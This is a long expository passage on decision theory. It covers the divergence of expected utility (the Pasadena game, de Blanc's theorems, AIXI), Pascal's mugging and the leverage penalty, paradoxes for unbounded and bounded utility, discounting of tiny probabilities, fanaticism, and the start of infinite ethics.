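$$\left(1-\frac12\right)-\frac14+\left(\frac13-\frac16\right)-\frac18+\cdots=\frac12-\frac14+\frac16-\frac18+\cdots=\frac12\ln 2$$

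Both sums contain the same terms, but the second is half the first. The gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, so we can reach any total by reordering the terms. To get 345, we add gains until the total passes 345, then losses until it drops below, then more gains, and so on. The terms shrink toward zero, so the total settles at 345.

Nover and Hájek imagine writing each outcome and its payoff on a card, then dropping the cards and picking them up in a different order. The game hasn't changed, so its value shouldn't either. An agent that adds up utilities over possible worlds has no natural order in which to add them, unlike someone valuing the game, who could at least follow the order in which the flips happen.

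Easwaran defends $\ln 2$ as the fair price, because the average payoff over a large enough fixed number of games will very probably be close to it. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, objects that this average may be a very poor guide to the value of a single game. The average also doesn't settle in this way for some similar games, such as Paul Bartha's Arroyo game, which gives the same series as Pasadena when the terms are added in order. *Perplexing expectations* suggests that extra axioms about preferences might fix a value for Pasadena, which the usual axioms leave open.

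### Utilities that outgrow their probabilities

An agent with the Solomonoff prior and an unbounded utility function faces such gambles in every decision. Suppose 300 bits of instructions, plus a description of a whole number $k$, are enough to simulate a world worth $2^k$ to the agent. Describing $k$ takes about $2\log_2 k$ bits, so this world adds roughly

$$\frac{2^k}{2^{300}\,k^2}$$

to the expected utility. At first these terms are tiny, but from $k=317$ on, every one of them is greater than 1, and they soon grow without limit.

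Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that expected utilities still don't converge under a prior that gives long programs much less weight than the Solomonoff prior does, if a computer can calculate the rate at which the weights shrink.

In de Blanc's setting, the environment is a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs, seen the outputs, and is considering a new input $k$. The proof makes three assumptions:

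- The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen.
- There is a computable function $\bar p$ such that, if program $n$ on some standard list describes one of these functions, its probability is at least $\bar p(n)>0$.
- The absolute value of the utility $U$ is always at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

The proof relies on a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Let $B(j)$ be the largest output on input $k$ from programs numbered up to $j$, ignoring those that never finish. De Blanc shows that $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose some computable function exceeded $B$ from some point on. By adding a constant, we could get a computable function $F$ that exceeded $B$ everywhere. But a program can use its own number on the list, so there is a program whose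 number is $m$ and which outputs $F(m)$ on input $k$. Then $B(m)$ is at least $F(m)$, which contradicts the assumption that $F$ is always larger.

The next step is to turn programs with large outputs into worlds with large utilities. For each program $n$, de Blanc constructs a world that reproduces everything the agent has seen. On the new input, this world runs program $n$ and returns an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. A computer can find the position of this world's own program on the list and use it to calculate a lower bound on the world's probability.

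Let $1/q(j)$ be the smallest of these lower bounds for the worlds built from programs up to number $j$. Since $q$ is computable (after rounding up to a whole number), $B(j)$ is at least $q(j)$ for infinitely many $j$. For each such $j$, take the program whose output is $B(j)$. The world built from it has a probability $p$ of at least $1/q(j)$ and a utility of absolute value at least $B(j)$, so

$$p\,|U|\ \ge\ \frac{B(j)}{q(j)}\ \ge\ 1$$

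The utilities grow without limit, so infinitely many different worlds satisfy this inequality. The terms of the expected utility series therefore don't shrink to zero, which they must do for the series to converge. So for a computable utility function and a prior of this kind, expected utilities converge exactly when the utility function is bounded.

#### Agents that keep acting

The 2007 theorem covers a single choice. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends it to an agent that alternates between acting and observing forever, and whose utility depends on the whole sequence of its perceptions. The expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined if a program can look at the beginnings of some sequences and guarantee minimum utilities for them, with no upper limit on those minimums. The utility function itself doesn't have to be computable.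 If a program can also guarantee maximum utilities with no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

Each world in this proof produces a fixed sequence of perceptions whatever the agent does, so no policy avoids the problem. Gathering evidence doesn't help either, because the sequences begin with everything the agent has already seen. Bayes' rule therefore never lowers the probability of these worlds.

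De Blanc considers the assumption that utility depends on the agent's perceptions perhaps the most questionable, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of the families themselves. If utility depends on the outside world, the theorem doesn't apply directly, and whether the sum converges depends on the utility function. But this change doesn't by itself make the sum converge, since a short program can describe an enormous number of happy families.

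Another way to avoid divergence is to use a utility function that is unbounded but uncomputable. De Blanc suggests making the utility of a sequence equal to its Kolmogorov complexity and claims that expected utility is then finite. This is true for the paper's example prior, which gives program number $i$ a weight of about $2^{-i}$, but not for the Solomonoff prior, whose weights shrink much more slowly. Under that prior, a sequence that encodes a whole number $n$ has a weight of at least about $1/(n\log^2 n)$ and typically a complexity of about $\log n$, so it adds about $1/(n\log n)$ to the expected utility. The sum of these terms diverges, though extremely slowly.

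#### Failed counterexamples

The theorem applies only to agents that give positive probability to every computable function that fits their observations, so an example with a hand-picked list of worlds doesn't refute it. Suppose an agent has tested inputs 1 to 10, and on input 11, world $n$ has probability $1/2^n$ and gives an outcome worth $n$. The expected utility is exactly 2, although utility has no upper limit. But the list omits infinitely many other computable functions that fit the first ten results, including one whose eleventh output is worth $10^{100}$.

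A second attempt keeps every world but divides each world's weight by its utility. If world $n$ has utility $U_n$ and weight proportional to $1/(2^nU_n)$, the sum converges. This prior violates the assumption about $\bar p$, because finding $U_n$ means running program $n$, which may never finish. An agent could consistently have such a prior, but its beliefs would then depend on what it wants, and two agents would disagree about the facts just because they have different tastes.

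#### Why AIXI escapes

AIXI avoids the problem because its utility is bounded. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the agent maximizes the expected sum of its rewards up to a final cycle $m$. If each reward is between 0 and 1, no future is worth more than $m$. If the agent lives forever but each cycle counts 1 percent less than the one before, no future is worth more than 100. In both cases, the expected utility has the same limit as the utility of a single future.

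Expected utility may not converge if the agent has a finite lifetime but a single reward can be arbitrarily large, or if rewards are limited but the agent lives forever without discounting. Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI for goals other than reward avoids this problem because they require its utility function to be continuous, which keeps utility bounded.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) illustrates the problem with a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill an enormous number of people if the agent refuses. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but as the threatened number of deaths grows, the probability that the threat is true can shrink much more slowly.

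The calculation is easier if the stranger offers to save lives. Suppose the complete hypothesis that the stranger can and will save $10^{100}$ people takes 400 bits to describe. Its prior weight is $2^{-400}$, so paying saves about $4\times10^{-21}$ lives in expectation, and the agent should keep its money. If the stranger raises the offer to $10^{200}$ lives, changing the exponent takes perhaps 10 more bits. This makes the hypothesis about a thousand times less probable, but the reward is $10^{100}$ times as large, so the expected number of lives saved rises to about $4\times10^{76}$.

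If the stranger offers $10^{10^{100}}$ lives, a number called a googolplex, and describing that number takes another 10 bits, the hypothesis has a weight of $2^{-420}$, or about $10^{-126}$. Multiplying a googolplex by this weight only reduces its exponent from $10^{100}$ to about $10^{100}-126$. For the weight to offset the number of lives, the description would need more than $10^{100}$ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

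Even a googolplex is small compared with some other numbers with short descriptions. Yudkowsky uses Donald Knuth's arrow notation, in which $3\uparrow\uparrow3$ means $3^{3^3}$, or 7,625,597,484,987. Adding a third arrow gives $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow3$, a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and a very short program can compute it.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) complains that people now use the name "Pascal's mugging" for any argument with high stakes. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, the mugger offers a quintillion days of happiness. This doesn't cause the convergence problem, because one can reasonably answer that the chance the mugger is honest is below one in a quintillion. Ordinary hypotheses about the observable universe don't cause it either, because the universe they describe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms.

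A common reply is that the stranger might just as well do the opposite, and kill all those people if the agent pays. This reply works only if the two probabilities match almost perfectly. With a googolplex lives at stake, a difference of one part in $10^{1000}$ would still outweigh everything else the agent cares about. The stranger's words are also evidence, however weak, so they are very unlikely to leave the two possibilities exactly balanced.

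A policy of always refusing, like the one described earlier for simulators, might deter real muggers, but the agent's prior includes hypotheses like the stranger's even if nobody mentions them. The agent might find that opening a door with its left hand is very slightly more likely to save a googolplex people than opening it with its right.

### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the agent should doubt that its position is so important. If $N$ people's lives depend on one decision, very few people can be in a position to make it. Yudkowsky makes this more precise by supposing that at most ten people can share responsibility for an outcome, and that at most ten such decisions can settle any one person's fate. A randomly chosen person then has at most a $100/N$ chance of being responsible for the fates of $N$ people. Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability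 a leverage penalty.

The penalty cancels the size of the offer. If we combine it with the usual penalty for the length $\ell$ of a hypothesis, the expected number of lives at stake is at most

$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\times\frac{100}{N_i}\times N_i\ =\ 100\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\ \le\ 100$$

The sum converges, and the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Both penalties are necessary, because with the leverage penalty alone, offers of $N$, $N+1$, $N+2$ lives and so on would each add the same amount, and the total would still be infinite.

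Yudkowsky uses people alive today to show that an agent with this prior could still come to believe that it was important. Suppose the future could contain $10^{80}$ centuries of life, and that it depends on the roughly $10^{11}$ people who have ever lived on Earth. The prior probability of being one of them is then about $10^{-68}$. Overcoming such a low prior probability takes about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes supply about a million bits per second, so looking around a room is enough.

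When a googolplex lives are at stake, no human lifetime could supply enough evidence to overcome the penalty. In Yudkowsky's story, the stranger tears open the sky to prove that the offer is genuine, and the agent still doesn't believe it. Later a colleague finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The agent rejects them too, because they imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, which would make the present generation too important.

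The agent may still act sensibly despite these beliefs. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the stranger is honest than if the stranger is lying. With the leverage penalty alone, seeing it raises the probability that the stranger is honest from about $1/N$ to $10^9/N$. Paying then saves about a billion lives in expectation, so the agent hands over the five dollars. It would do the same whatever number the stranger named, because only the strength of the evidence matters. Yudkowsky finds it suspicious that the agent pays while remaining practically certain that paying does no good. A person who saw the sky open would more sensibly conclude that the prior was wrong.

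#### Why simplicity does not provide the penalty

The Solomonoff prior does not impose a leverage penalty on the hypothesis that the stranger's offer is real. A hypothesis must specify which of the $N$ people the agent is, and picking out a typical person takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, which multiplies the weight by $1/N$. But the person who receives the offer can be picked out by a short description, "the one the simulator speaks to", whose length does not depend on $N$. The prior therefore reduces the weight of the hypothesis that the agent is an ordinary inhabitant of a huge world much more than that of the hypothesis that the agent is the person on whom the world depends.

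To get the leverage penalty, we would have to divide each world's weight equally among everyone in it, however easy some of them are to describe. Yudkowsky proposes dividing it among all the events in the world's network of causes and effects. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to this prior, for the same reason it doesn't apply to the one that divides by utility, because no program can always tell how many events another program will simulate. This prior is better justified than the earlier one, since it depends on how many events a world contains and not on what the agent wants. But if a world contains infinitely many events, its weight can't be divided equally among them, for the same reason as in the fair lottery.

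Yudkowsky also considered penalizing programs for using a lot of time or memory. This would make worlds with a googolplex people very improbable, but it would also favour a world in which the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop.

The leverage penalty doesn't cover every large stake. In de Blanc's proof, the utility can come from a sequence of perceptions that a single agent receives, so the proof doesn't need a large population in which that agent would be unusual. A mugger could likewise threaten one person with a googolplex years of pain. Yudkowsky's version of the penalty might handle that case by counting moments of life instead of people, since very few of the victim's moments would come before the decision.

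Copies are harder to deal with. Suppose a world contains a googolplex agents who all reason alike, and each is deciding only what to have for lunch. An agent that treats its choice as settling what all of them do, as some of the embedded agents described earlier would, is deciding about a googolplex lunches. The $1/N$ penalty for an unusual position doesn't apply, because the agent is in the same position as all the others. Yudkowsky called the proposal weak and the problem wide open, which still seems fair.

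### What would the agent do?

If every policy has an infinite expected utility, they all tie, and the agent has no reason to prefer curing a disease to spreading it. If the expected utilities are undefined, it can't compare them at all. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers a choice between the Pasadena game and a sure payoff of 100. The game has no expected value, so expected utility theory permits either choice. Hájek and Smithson argue that someone who assigns any nonzero probability to the Pasadena game following from either meal can't choose between pizza and Chinese food.

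The difference between two policies' expected utilities is also undefined when one policy starts with action A and the other with action B. Terms for worlds that ignore the agent's actions cancel when we subtract. But each of de Blanc's scripted worlds has one variant that plays the script only if the agent's first action is A, and another that plays it only if the first action is B. By the same Busy Beaver argument, there are infinitely many terms of at least 1 in favour of each action, so the sum of the differences does not converge.

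A physical machine would still act, because it would have to stop calculating at some point. Suppose it adds up the advantage of A over B one hypothesis at a time, and the first 999 hypotheses, which describe ordinary worlds, favour A by 5. The thousandth has a weight of $2^{-400}$, and if it is true, B is better by $2^{500}$. The total now favours B by about $2^{100}$. The ten-thousandth has a weight of $2^{-900}$, and if it is true, A is better by $2^{1100}$, so the total then favours A by about $2^{200}$.

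Suppose the other hypotheses make little difference. The machine then chooses A if it stops after 999 hypotheses, B after 5,000 and A again after 20,000. Stopping later doesn't make the choice more accurate, because the totals don't converge. A faster processor, or a programming language that lists the same hypotheses in a different order, could reverse the decision without any new evidence.

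## Can an agent make consistent choices among gambles with unlimited stakes?

In 2022 Paul Christiano proved that a few modest rules about preferences contradict each other if outcomes can keep getting better without limit. So an agent whose expected utilities don't converge can't solve the problem just by preferring some gambles to others without using utilities.

### A lottery that is better than itself

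Write $A<B$ if the agent prefers $B$ to $A$, and $\tfrac12A+\tfrac12B$ for a gamble in which a fair coin decides between them. Christiano makes three assumptions:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers $B$ to $A$ and also $A$ to $B$.
- Unlimited stakes: there is an endless sequence of outcomes $x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots$ such that the agent would always swap $x_n$ for an even chance of $x_{n+1}$, with $x_0$ if it loses. In symbols, $x_n<\tfrac12x_0+\tfrac12x_{n+1}$.
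- Dominance: replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the lottery better, even if it has infinitely many prizes.

For example, $x_0$ could be no extra life, $x_1$ one extra year of happy life, $x_2$ three years, $x_3$ nine, and so on. Anyone who would trade any number of years for an even chance of three times as many satisfies the second assumption.

Now consider the lottery

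$$L=\tfrac12x_0+\tfrac14x_1+\tfrac18x_2+\tfrac1{16}x_3+\cdots$$

Replace each prize with a coin flip between $x_0$ and the next prize up. Each replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than $L$. But the new lottery is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12x_0+\tfrac12x_1\right)+\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12x_0+\tfrac12x_2\right)+\tfrac18\left(\tfrac12x_0+\tfrac12x_3\right)+\cdots$$

The chances of $x_0$ add up to $\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16}+\cdots=\tfrac12$, and $x_1$, $x_2$ and the rest have the same chances as before. The new lottery is therefore $L$, so the agent prefers $L$ to $L$, which violates antisymmetry. The proof doesn't need a utility function or assume that the agent can compare every pair of gambles.

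If outcomes can also get worse without limit, a weaker form of dominance is enough for a contradiction. It requires only that a lottery is worse than a fixed outcome if every part of the lottery is worse than that outcome, and likewise for better. Suppose somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The payoff is +1 if this takes one toss, and each further toss multiplies the payoff by −3, giving +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on. If the agent learns that the game ended on toss 1 or 2, it considers the game worse than nothing, because the possible loss is three times as large as the possible gain but only half as likely. The same is true for tosses 3 and 4, and for every later pair, so the whole game is worse than nothing. But we can also pair toss 2 with toss 3, toss 4 with toss 5, and so on. Every pair is then better than nothing, and so is toss 1, so the whole game is also better than nothing.

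One reply is to keep unlimited stakes and give up lotteries like $L$. An agent could have preferences only over lotteries in which very good outcomes are improbable enough for expected utility to converge. Mixing finitely many of these lotteries always gives another one, and so does updating one of them on an event that had positive probability. Only infinite mixtures can have expected utilities that don't converge, and the agent doesn't have to accept them.

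This is consistent, but Christiano answers that our uncertainty already looks like $L$, at least if we care about how many happy people the universe will contain. An agent with the Solomonoff prior and a computable, unbounded utility function can't avoid such lotteries either, by de Blanc's theorem from the previous section. Another suggestion is to have beliefs about only finitely many outcomes at a time. Christiano objects that a child may one day face any of infinitely many decisions, so parents deciding how to raise the child already face infinitely many outcomes.

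Christiano thinks someone committed to unbounded utility should probably stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, but has no replacement. These doubts began with practical questions, such as how valuable it is to speed up technological progress. Christiano could not get a coherent answer when utility was proportional to population.

### The deathbed tickets

The problem doesn't depend on infinite lotteries. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each ticket after that multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

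Each swap looks clearly worth making, but after 693 swaps the ticket is more likely to fail than to work, and after 4,603 its chance of working is below 1 percent. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers $10^{50{,}000}$ years with a probability of less than one in $10^{21}$, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking such gambles has one of three unattractive features. A reckless agent will give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a good enough outcome, so it accepts the last ticket. A timid agent will pass up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, so it refuses one of the swaps, however many years the devil offers. An agent with non-transitive preferences approves of every swap but prefers the first ticket to the last. These are the only options because, if every swap is an improvement and preferences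 are transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first.

The non-transitive agent is the easiest to exploit. If it will pay a cent for every swap, including one from the last ticket back to the first, it ends up with its original ticket and \$500.01 less. This is a money pump, which *Money-Pump Arguments* defines as a situation in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

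A reckless agent faces a problem like the St Petersburg paradox even if it doesn't maximize expected utility. Because it is reckless, we can choose prizes $x_1,x_2,\ldots$ so that it prefers a $1/2^n$ chance of $x_n$ to getting $x_{n-1}$ for certain. A gamble that gives a $1/2^n$ chance of $x_n$ for every $n$ is at least as good as any one of these chances alone. The agent therefore prefers the gamble to $x_{n-1}$ for every $n$, and so to every prize it could win.

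### Good bets that always lose a dollar

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee published a Dutch book against agents with unbounded utility. In the version that Arntzenius and colleagues give, dollars stand for utility and somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The agent can accept or refuse each bet on an endless list:

| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 |
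|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +\$3 | | | |
| Bet 2 | −\$4 | +\$9 | | |
| Bet 3 | | −\$10 | +\$21 | |
| Bet 4 | | | −\$22 | +\$45 |
| Bet 5 | | | | −\$46 |
| All bets | −\$1 | −\$1 | −\$1 | −\$1 |

(Bet 1 also loses \$1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero.) The first bet has an expected value of \$1.50, the second 25 cents, the third 12.5 cents, and so on. The agent expects to gain from every bet, but if it takes them all it is certain to lose a dollar. Each win has to outweigh a loss that is twice as likely, so the payoffs have to keep growing.

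Arntzenius and colleagues answer, as they did for Eve and the apple, that the agent may be perfectly rational but unable to bind itself to stop. A comment on the forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compares the bets to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 and so on. The total of that sum, like the Pasadena game's, depends on how we add it up, but people don't take this to mean that there is a largest whole number.

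An agent that can commit in advance to stopping avoids the sure loss, but it still has to decide whether to accept a nearly certain loss for a tiny chance of a huge prize. If it takes the first twenty bets, its expected gain is almost exactly \$2. But it has a 99.9998 percent chance of losing a dollar, and nearly all the expected value comes from a chance of about one in a million of winning \$3,145,725. With more bets, the loss becomes more probable and the prize gets larger.

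### Putting a limit on utility

An agent with a bounded utility function is timid. Suppose $n$ extra years are worth $n/(n+100)$ to the agent, which is always less than 1. It accepts the devil's first five swaps and then holds a ticket for 100,000 years that works 99.5 percent of the time. This ticket has an expected utility of 0.994016. The next ticket works with probability 0.994015, so the agent would refuse it no matter how many years it offered.

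This seems sensible for years of one person's life, but less so when other people's lives are at stake. Suppose the same function applies to the total number of years an agent gives to a million people. The agent can give each of them one extra year, or toss a single coin that gives everyone 1,000 years or nothing. The sure year has a utility of 0.9999 and the coin toss only about 0.5, so the agent chooses the sure year. But the coin toss gives everyone 500 expected years, so if more expected years are better for each person, the agent has chosen the worse option for everyone. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) proves more generally that if the value of a world is the sum of people's wellbeing, agents with bounded utility will sometimes choose a gamble that is better for no one and worse for some.

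Bounded utility also makes an agent's choices depend on things it can't affect. If distant galaxies or past centuries already contain a huge amount of good, the agent's utility is close to its limit, and nothing it does now can add much. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, the people of a utopia are nearly sure that their history was equally happy. They can help everyone alive a little if that is true, or help a few people if it is false. Suppose the first option would add one billionth to utility, because the world is already so good, while the second would add one hundredth but has only a one-in-a-million chance of helping. The second option then has ten times the expected gain, so an agent with bounded utility can also favor a very unlikely payoff.

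One bounded utility function for happy lives avoids some of this dependence. If $n$ happy lives have utility $-2^{-n}$, adding one more distant life to every outcome halves all the utilities and leaves their order unchanged. Russell (2021) points out in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that the function has no lower limit if negative values of $n$ represent unhappy lives. Ten unhappy lives then have a utility of −1,024 and twenty have −1,048,576. The agent is now reckless about bad outcomes, since it would choose ten unhappy lives for certain over a one-in-a-thousand chance of twenty.

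Choosing where to set the limit is also hard. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues that a limit low enough to affect real decisions looks like indifference to large numbers of people, while an agent with a very high limit will act as if it had none. The post reports that imagined utopias seem to approach a best possible one, whereas someone who only wanted paper clips could always imagine a better world by adding more. Arntzenius and colleagues think preferences without a limit are coherent too. They imagine Methuselah saying that, however small the chance of success, he would prefer a gamble on enough extra years of life to a guaranteed dollar.

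Bounding utility doesn't prevent every problem with endless choices. *Trust in Bayes* describes a trader whose offer rises a little each day the agent waits but never reaches \$1. An agent that always waits another day gets nothing, as with the button described earlier, whose reward grew the longer the agent waited. Tarsney (2023) notes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that an agent with bounded utility may still care more about tiny changes in probability than about certain benefits. If humanity will probably survive and have a future whose value is close to the limit, saving a life adds almost no utility, so the agent prefers a minute reduction in the risk of extinction.

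Even so, the case for bounded utility is strong for agents with very broad priors. Bounded utility satisfies all the dominance rules in this section, and expected utility converges whatever the prior is. It leads to odd choices, but the agent can make them consistently.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had described the St Petersburg game the year before, suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this rule in 2019. An agent that follows it can keep an unbounded utility function and still refuse Pascal's mugger.

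The effect of ignoring small probabilities depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose it ignores anything less likely than one in a million, and somebody offers it a 50 percent chance of ten happy years. If those years could go in ten million equally likely ways, each has a probability of one in 20 million, so an agent that lists them separately ignores them all. The Solomonoff prior has the same problem in an extreme form. Every program of 30 bits or more starts with a weight below one in a billion, and a program that describes our physics is probably much longer.

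Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, called tail discounting. The agent ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. Its choices then no longer depend on how it divides up the outcomes. But the agent becomes extremely sensitive to probabilities near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, the agent will give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of something good enough. It would also prefer a chance just above the threshold of creating one happy life to a chance just below it of creating $10^{80}$ happy lives.

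The agent's preferences can also reverse as it learns more. Suppose it ignores chances below one in a million and may get one of two tickets. One ticket has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning \$1 billion, and the other pays \$100 for certain. The agent prefers the first. Now suppose there is only a 1 percent chance that whichever ticket it holds will be valid. The chance of winning the billion is then 1 in 10 million, which the agent ignores, so it prefers the second. If it starts with the first ticket, it will pay a cent to swap. If it then learns that the ticket is valid, it will pay another cent to swap back.

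This violates independence, the rule that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, shouldn't change which is better. The agent could avoid the loss by foreseeing the second swap or by sticking to an earlier plan. Kosonen examines several such policies and still considers these money pumps a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities.

Another agent might refuse to give the mugger's claims an exact probability and prefer options whose odds it knows. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that under general conditions an agent with this preference can be exploited too. Money-pump arguments usually assume that a rational agent expects to choose rationally later, even after choosing irrationally. Theirs doesn't need that assumption, so it is harder to dismiss.

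#### Small changes in probability

Tarsney argues that most real decisions involve a small change in a middling probability, not a tiny probability. For example, a vote might raise a candidate's chance of winning from 50 percent to very slightly more. Tail discounting doesn't affect such cases. An agent that also prefers modest certain benefits in these cases has to ignore small differences in probability, and Tarsney shows that this makes its preferences cyclic.

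Suppose the agent ignores differences in probability of up to 1 in 1,000. It is certain to get 1,001 happy years, and somebody is about to draw a number from 1 to 1,000. The agent can make a series of trades. Each trade adds one year whatever the number is, but takes away 1,001 years if one particular number is drawn, a different number for each trade. The agent accepts every trade because it counts the extra year and ignores the 1-in-1,000 chance of loss. After 1,000 trades, it has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,001 whichever number is drawn. It is now certain to get 1,000 years, one fewer than it started with, so it prefers its original position.

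### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* defends a less demanding rule, under which the agent may choose any option that is not stochastically dominated. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level.

Uncertainty about the rest of the universe makes this rule much stronger than it looks. Suppose an agent can save one life for certain or take a 1 percent chance of saving 106. Neither option dominates the other, because the first is more likely to save at least one life and the second is more likely to save at least two. But suppose the agent cares about the total amount of good in the universe, measured in lives, and is very unsure what that total is. One total is the most probable, and the probability falls by 0.1 percent with each life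 above or below it.

If we add this uncertainty to both options, the gamble dominates, meaning that it gives a better chance of reaching every total. With a prize of 105 lives it would not dominate, so for this choice the rule closely follows expected value. For chances of 1 in 1,000 or less, however, no prize is large enough to make the gamble dominate. The agent therefore has to take reasonable risks but may ignore extremely long shots. Its uncertainty about the rest of the universe determines the cut-off, so it doesn't have to choose one in advance.

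The rule's weakness is that it gives little guidance about long shots. Russell calls this rejection of recklessness half-hearted, because the rule lets the agent either refuse the mugger or pay. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney proposes that such an agent treat its past choices as settling its preferences. In the series of 1,000 trades, it would make 999 and refuse the last, because that trade would leave it certainly worse off than at the start. The agent avoids a sure loss, but only narrowly, since it began with 1,001 years for certain and now has a 99.9 percent chance of only 999.

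### Accepting recklessness

Hayden Wilkinson defends recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, with an argument that uses the same kind of background uncertainty. Suppose an agent that isn't reckless would choose the sure life in the example over the 1 percent chance of 106 if it knew the total in the rest of the universe, whatever that total was. While it is uncertain of the total, stochastic dominance makes it choose the gamble. It therefore knows that research into how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, for example, could make it regret its choice, whatever the research found. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than being reckless. For any agent that isn't reckless, we can find a gamble and a background that put it in this position.

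Russell replies that reckless agents are in the same position. Suppose an agent can play one of two separate games like St Petersburg, and the second has slightly better prizes with the same probabilities. The agent judges the second game better. But whatever the result of the second game, the prize is finite, so once the agent sees it, it would rather play the first game. The agent knows this in advance, so it too makes a judgment that it knows more information will overturn. The principle behind Wilkinson's argument therefore counts against recklessness as well.

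In a 2021 paper, Russell and Yoaav Isaacs consider an agent with such preferences that owns a ticket for the St Petersburg game. After seeing its prize, the agent can pay \$100 to swap it for a new ticket. It will pay no matter what it won, because every prize is worth less to it than a new ticket. It can foresee this, so it would pay up to \$100 beforehand to avoid learning the result, much as the agent with the two face-down lottery tickets would pay not to look.

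Reckless agents also have to care about distant galaxies, which was one of the objections to timid ones. Russell shows this with three games whose prizes are happy lives. Game $W$ gives 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Games $X$ and $Y$ each give 1, 3, 7 and so on with the same probabilities, so $W$ is better than either. If events elsewhere made no difference, playing $W$ both here and in a distant galaxy would be better than playing $X$ here and $Y$ there. But suppose a coin flip links the games. On heads, $X$ gives 1 life and $Y$ gives twice $W$'s prize minus 1, and on tails they swap. Each game still has the right probabilities, but together they always give twice $W$'s prize, the same total as getting $W$'s prize in both places, so neither combination is better. An agent that cares only about the number of happy lives and respects stochastic dominance therefore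 can't always ignore what happens elsewhere, whether it is reckless or timid.

Russell doesn't conclude that recklessness is false, because weaker versions of the same principles support it. But these weaker versions are less convincing as arguments for recklessness, since it is hard to see why they would hold for finitely many possibilities but not for infinitely many. Beckstead and Thomas add that a reckless agent would prefer any chance of an infinitely good outcome to any finite good. If its descendants could either build a utopia or look for a way to create infinite value, they might spend almost everything on the search and continue as long as there was any chance of success.

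An agent that is unsure which theory of value is right may find it hard to avoid recklessness. Suppose it gives 99 percent weight to a theory with bounded utility $u_1$ and 1 percent to one with unbounded utility $u_2$, and combines them as $0.99u_1+0.01u_2$. The combined utility is also unbounded, so the agent is reckless, and would be even if the second theory's weight were one in a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas show that this follows whenever the agent and its theories all maximize expected utility and the agent accepts every judgment the theories agree on. The agent could avoid recklessness by following only the theory it finds most plausible, or by giving every reckless theory a weight of exactly zero.

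## How can worlds of infinite value be compared?

The prizes in the previous section were all finite, though unbounded in size. A single world can also contain infinitely many happy and unhappy lives. An agent that adds up the value of those lives gets no usable total, and even a small probability of living in such a world can leave the agent with no reason to prefer any act to any other.

### Why every act looks equally good

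Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls a world canonically infinite if, for some positive amount $\varepsilon$, infinitely many things in it are each worth at least $\varepsilon$ and infinitely many are each worth $-\varepsilon$ or less. These things could be lives, experiences or whole societies. Such a world contains infinite amounts of both good and bad. An agent can add or remove only a finite amount of either, and in cardinal arithmetic, the usual arithmetic of infinite sizes, a finite change leaves an infinite total the same. Neither ending a famine nor causing one would therefore change the total good or the total bad.

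The problem arises even if the agent doubts that its world is like this. If it gives canonically infinite worlds a probability of one in a million, the expected amount of good is a millionth of infinity, which is still infinite, and so is the expected amount of bad. Both are infinite whatever the agent does, so no act has a higher expected value than any other. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. Comparing the average value of lives doesn't help, because one life makes no difference to an average over infinitely many.

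A limit on utility, which made expected utilities converge in the previous section, doesn't help either. If $n$ happy lives have utility $n/(n+100)$, every world with infinitely many happy lives has a utility of 1. If a world also has infinitely many unhappy lives, it has no total to put into the formula.

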